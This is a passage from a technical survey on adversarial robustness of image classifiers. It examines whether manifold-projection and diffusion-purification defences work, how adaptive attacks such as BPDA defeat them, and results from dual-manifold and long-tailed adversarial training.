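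Boundary tilting can still occur when the data are noisy, but the noise limits how steep the tilt can be. In the earlier example, the data had a standard deviation of 0.001 in the second coordinate, and a classifier with weights (1, 50) made essentially no errors. Adding noise of 1/255 to both coordinates raises its error rate only to about one in 2.5 million, and the boundary is still 0.02 from the data. With weights (1, 200), though, the same noise raises the error rate from one in 3.5 million to 11%, so a classifier trained on noisy data would be less likely to tilt that steeply.

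The argument from directions the data never use needs more revision, because noisy data use every direction a little. Training then does change the weights along those directions, but slowly. In a linear model trained on half the squared error with a step size of 0.1, noise of 1/255 halves an otherwise unused weight about every 450,000 steps, so training may well stop before the weight has changed much.

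The claim that regular adversarial examples have zero probability doesn't hold. Errors also don't divide sharply into on-manifold and off-manifold, because the faint but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied fit neither category well. If being on the manifold is a matter of degree, these patterns are low-variance directions that carry information about the label.

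## Does keeping inputs on the manifold make a classifier robust?

If regular attacks work by pushing images off the data manifold, then moving each image back onto it before classification should undo them. Several defences try to do this, but attacks designed with these defences in mind broke or badly weakened most of them. Because the defences rely on imperfect models of the manifold, their failures are only weak evidence against the off-manifold account.

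### Projecting an image back

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, use a generator $G$ trained on unaltered images. To classify an image $x$, their defence works as follows:

1. Pick a random latent code $z$ and decode it into an image $G(z)$.
2. Adjust the code by gradient descent to reduce $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$.
3. Repeat from other random codes and keep the closest image found.
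4. Classify that image instead of $x$.

Projection should hardly change an unaltered digit, because the generator should be able to produce a close match. Projection should also remove an adversarial pattern, because the generator shouldn't be able to reproduce it.

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes almost the same procedure, called Invert and Classify. It also rejects any image too far from its projection. The paper presents it as an example of a defence that doesn't work.

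PixelDefend looks for a more probable image near $x$ instead of the nearest image that a generator can draw:

$$\max_{x^*}\ p(x^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x^*-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

An exact search would take far too long, so Song and colleagues go through the image one colour value at a time, replacing each with the most likely value under PixelCNN within the allowed range. They reported that this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack they tried.

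Even a perfect projection onto the manifold would leave on-manifold mistakes. By Fawzi and colleagues' measurements, this projection would make their ordinary Wide ResNet roughly 15 to 30 times as robust on CIFAR-10, but an L2 change of 0.33 or less would still be enough to change the network's answer on a quarter of the images.

### Attacks that go through the defence

An attacker who knows about a projection step needs the gradient of the whole system, including that step. The step often involves a long chain of computations, and the gradient through it vanishes or becomes useless. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A purifier $g$ is supposed to return nearly the same image, so the attacker runs it normally but treats it as doing nothing when computing the gradient:

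$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but many steps together still find adversarial examples. The attack cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, from a reported 46%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

Defense-GAN failed for a different reason. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's latent space for images that were close to a given MNIST digit but misclassified. They found one for every digit they attacked, and the changes were only 1.46 times as large as those needed without a defence. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged, so it wouldn't help.

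The real Defense-GAN resisted these images because its projection was inexact. It moved them to slightly different images, which the classifier often labeled correctly. BPDA then reduced accuracy to 55%, and an attack in the 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* reduced it to 3%, or 5% with Defense-GAN's original settings. Jalal and colleagues added random noise during the latent search so that the attack would still work if the projection landed slightly off target. They allowed an L2 change of up to 4.0, though fooling an undefended network took only 1.45 on average, so some of the altered digits may have become ambiguous.

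PixelDefend's failure doesn't refute the off-manifold account of adversarial examples. PixelDefend searches one value at a time, so it may not find the most probable image, and an image that is probable under PixelCNN isn't necessarily on the manifold.

The Defense-GAN result is harder to explain on this account, because the mistakes remain even if the projection is perfect. But a generator's range isn't the data manifold, so the misclassified images could be malformed digits, which are still off-manifold adversarial examples. If they are good digits, they are on-manifold mistakes that projection can't fix, and the factor of 1.46 suggests that leaving the manifold gave the attacker only a modest advantage on MNIST.

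The FONTS letters are a cleaner test because their generator is exact. Projection did undo regular attacks on these letters, but the attacker hadn't accounted for the projection.

### Adding noise and removing it

*DiffPure*, the method in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), uses a diffusion model instead of an explicit projection. It first mixes the image with random noise $\xi$,

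$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\xi,$$

where a smaller $\bar\alpha_t$ means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise before the classifier labels the result.

The first evaluation reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. BPDA is a poor test of this defence because, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains, diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably, so treating them as leaving images unchanged gives the attacker a bad gradient. Better attacks compute the gradient through the denoising steps and average it over many draws of the noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended such an attack, and *ADBM* (2024) developed a stronger one. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, went further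 and gave the attacker the exact noise the defence would use.

| Evaluation of diffusion purification | CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 70.6–71.3% |
| *Robust Evaluation*, 2023 | 46.8–51.1% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | 45.8% |
| Liu and Wei, attacker knows the noise | 23.7% |
| Another team, attacker knows the noise | 16.8% |

For comparison, the most robust network in Bunzel's figures reaches about 75%.

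More recent work hasn't reversed the trend. *FlowPure* (2025) tested several purifiers, including DiffPure, against attackers with full access and found none of them good enough for practical use. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but still uses a full-gradient version of AutoAttack for its comparisons.

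Purification looks much better when the attacker doesn't know about it. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), AutoAttack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, and purifying the same attacked images restored it to as much as 65.6%. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studied attacks on images of web-shop pages, raising the noise level from 0.048 to 0.175 increased accuracy under attack from 33.3% to 75.0%, while adapting the noise to each page brought no further gain. JPEG compression, a much simpler defence, kept 40.0% accuracy against attackers who didn't know about it but only 8.3% against attackers who did.

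### Do purified images move closer to the originals?

Liu and Wei found that DiffPure moved attacked images further from the clean originals, although its developers had described purification as recovering the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. Purified images were also less similar to the originals on a measure of visual structure. The same thing happened on ImageNet, with other versions of the denoising process, and when the perturbation was random noise.

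This rules out the idea that purification works by restoring the original pixels, but not that it returns images to the manifold. A slightly different picture of the same dog could be 3.64 from the original and still be a natural photograph. The FID between attacked and clean images fell after purification, as we would expect if the attacked images had moved towards the data. But FID didn't consistently predict which purifiers were more robust.

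Much of the measured robustness depends on randomness. When Liu and Wei purified one image repeatedly with fresh noise, the results were typically a distance of 3.28 from their average. With the noise fixed, purification pulls nearby images together. When Liu and Wei purified many slightly altered copies of the image with the same noise, the copies' distance from their average fell from about 1.00 to 0.24.

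With fresh noise, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% when the attacker averaged over the noise. With known noise it was 23.7%. Liu and Wei treat the last figure as genuine robustness and the rest as a result of poor attacks. That is too harsh on the defence, because real attackers can't know the noise in advance. Let $c(\delta,\xi)$ be 1 if the classifier is right after change $\delta$ and noise $\xi$, and 0 otherwise. Then

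$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\,[c(\delta,\xi)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\min_\delta\ c(\delta,\xi)\big].$$

The left side is accuracy when the attacker must choose one change before the noise is drawn, and the right side is accuracy when the attacker can choose a different change for each draw. For Liu and Wei's purifier, the true accuracy with fresh noise is therefore between about 24% and 59%, assuming that their known-noise attack was close to the best possible. (An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly also gets several chances.)

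### Why purification helps at all

To explain the robustness that remains when the noise is known, Liu and Wei measured how much purification shrinks a small random change $\eta$ to an image $x_0$. With $g_\xi$ for the purifier using fixed noise, the compression rate is

$$\frac{\|g_\xi(x_0+\eta)-g_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|}.$$

Running more steps of noise and denoising lowered this rate and raised accuracy:

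| Steps | Compression rate | Accuracy with known noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

At a rate of 0.231, an attack with a budget of 8/255 is about as strong as one at 1.8/255 when it reaches the classifier. Liu and Wei used the classifier's own vulnerability to such weakened attacks to predict an accuracy of 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%.

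The shrinking is stronger in some directions than in others. For normally distributed data, one small denoising step of size $h$ multiplies a change along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ by $1-h/\sigma^2$. If $h$ is 0.009, a change along a direction with variance 0.01 shrinks by 90%, while a change along a direction with variance 1 shrinks by less than 1%. Liu and Wei found a similar pattern in real diffusion models, which compressed off-manifold changes and mostly preserved on-manifold ones.

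The success of purification is the best support for the off-manifold account among these defences, because the gain comes from suppressing changes in directions where images barely vary. But those directions can also carry the faint, predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, and ordinary smoothing suppresses fine detail too. The result therefore shows that low-variance directions matter to attackers, but not that classifiers get attacked images wrong because the images have left a manifold.

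### Training on both kinds of example

Instead of moving images back at test time, researchers can train a classifier to handle changes both on and off the manifold. Lin and colleagues did this with Dual Manifold Adversarial Training, using their On-Manifold ImageNet dataset, where every image has an exact latent code $w$. For each image, they add the losses from a pixel attack and a latent attack:

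$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(G(w_i)+\delta),y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f_\theta(G(w_i+\lambda)),y_i\big)\Big].$$

The budgets were $\epsilon = 4/255$ and $\eta = 0.02$, and both attacks took five steps. As in Xiao and colleagues' joint training, the network kept most of the robustness that each kind of training gives separately. Lin and colleagues also tested it on attacks that it hadn't met in training:

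| Unseen attack | Pixel training | Latent training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.76% | 22.39% | 31.78% |
| Snow | 46.39% | 28.38% | 51.19% |
| Elastic stretching | 50.32% | 48.74% | 56.09% |
| Gabor noise (striped patterns) | 50.43% | 5.19% | 51.61% |
| JPEG distortion | 10.23% | 0.49% | 14.31% |
| L2 | 41.98% | 5.92% | 51.36% |
| L1 | 21.21% | 14.67% | 29.68% |

Joint training did best on all seven. It slightly reduced robustness to pixel attacks of the kind used in training, where accuracy under the most damaging attack on each image fell from 38.80% to 36.66%. Most of the gains carried over to the original photographs, where accuracy under fog rose from 23.28% with pixel training to 36.25% with joint training.

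Joint training uses two adversarial images per original instead of one, so some of its benefit may come from the extra variety rather than from the manifold. Latent training alone gives little protection from L2 attacks but improves accuracy by more than nine points when added to pixel training, which suggests that variety may play a part.

Jalal and colleagues instead alternated the two kinds of training. In each round, they searched a generator's latent space for pairs of similar digits that an adversarially trained MNIST network labelled differently, took one training step to reduce the disagreement on 50 such pairs, then resumed ordinary adversarial training. After about ten rounds, the network's accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 1.5 was 96.26%, compared with 91.88% for TRADES, a strong variant of adversarial training.

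At a budget of 2.5, TRADES fell to 69.59% but their network still scored 95.21%. Athalye and colleagues list such insensitivity to the budget among the signs that an attack is missing mistakes that exist. About ten training steps on generated pairs also seem too few for such a large gain, so the result needs testing with stronger attacks.

### A manifold constraint for rare classes

Xian and colleagues apply the idea to long-tailed data, in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. In their main tests, the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. They argue that attacks on rare classes drift into parts of feature space where no real images lie, so training on those attacks wastes effort. Their penalty for leaving a class's "manifold" of features is meant to prevent this. A separate term in the training loss spreads the classes out at equal angles.

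On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the manifold penalty alone raised overall accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.9% to 27.6%, and accuracy on the rarest classes from 12.1% to 15.8%. The equal-angle term alone raised these to 28.6% and 14.9%, and the full method raised them to 34.6% and 20.0%.

These gains are hard to interpret. The paper reports the full method's overall accuracy in the same setting as 34.6% in one table and 31.5% in another, and this 3.1-point gap is larger than the 1.7-point gain attributed to the manifold penalty. Also, if each generator has learned only its class's average features, the penalty only keeps attacked images near that average.

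Xian and colleagues also offer a proof that their training limits the damage from any attack within the budget. The proof assumes that off-manifold attacks add almost nothing to the risk because real data almost never fall off the manifold. But an attacker can move every image off the manifold, however rarely real data occur there.
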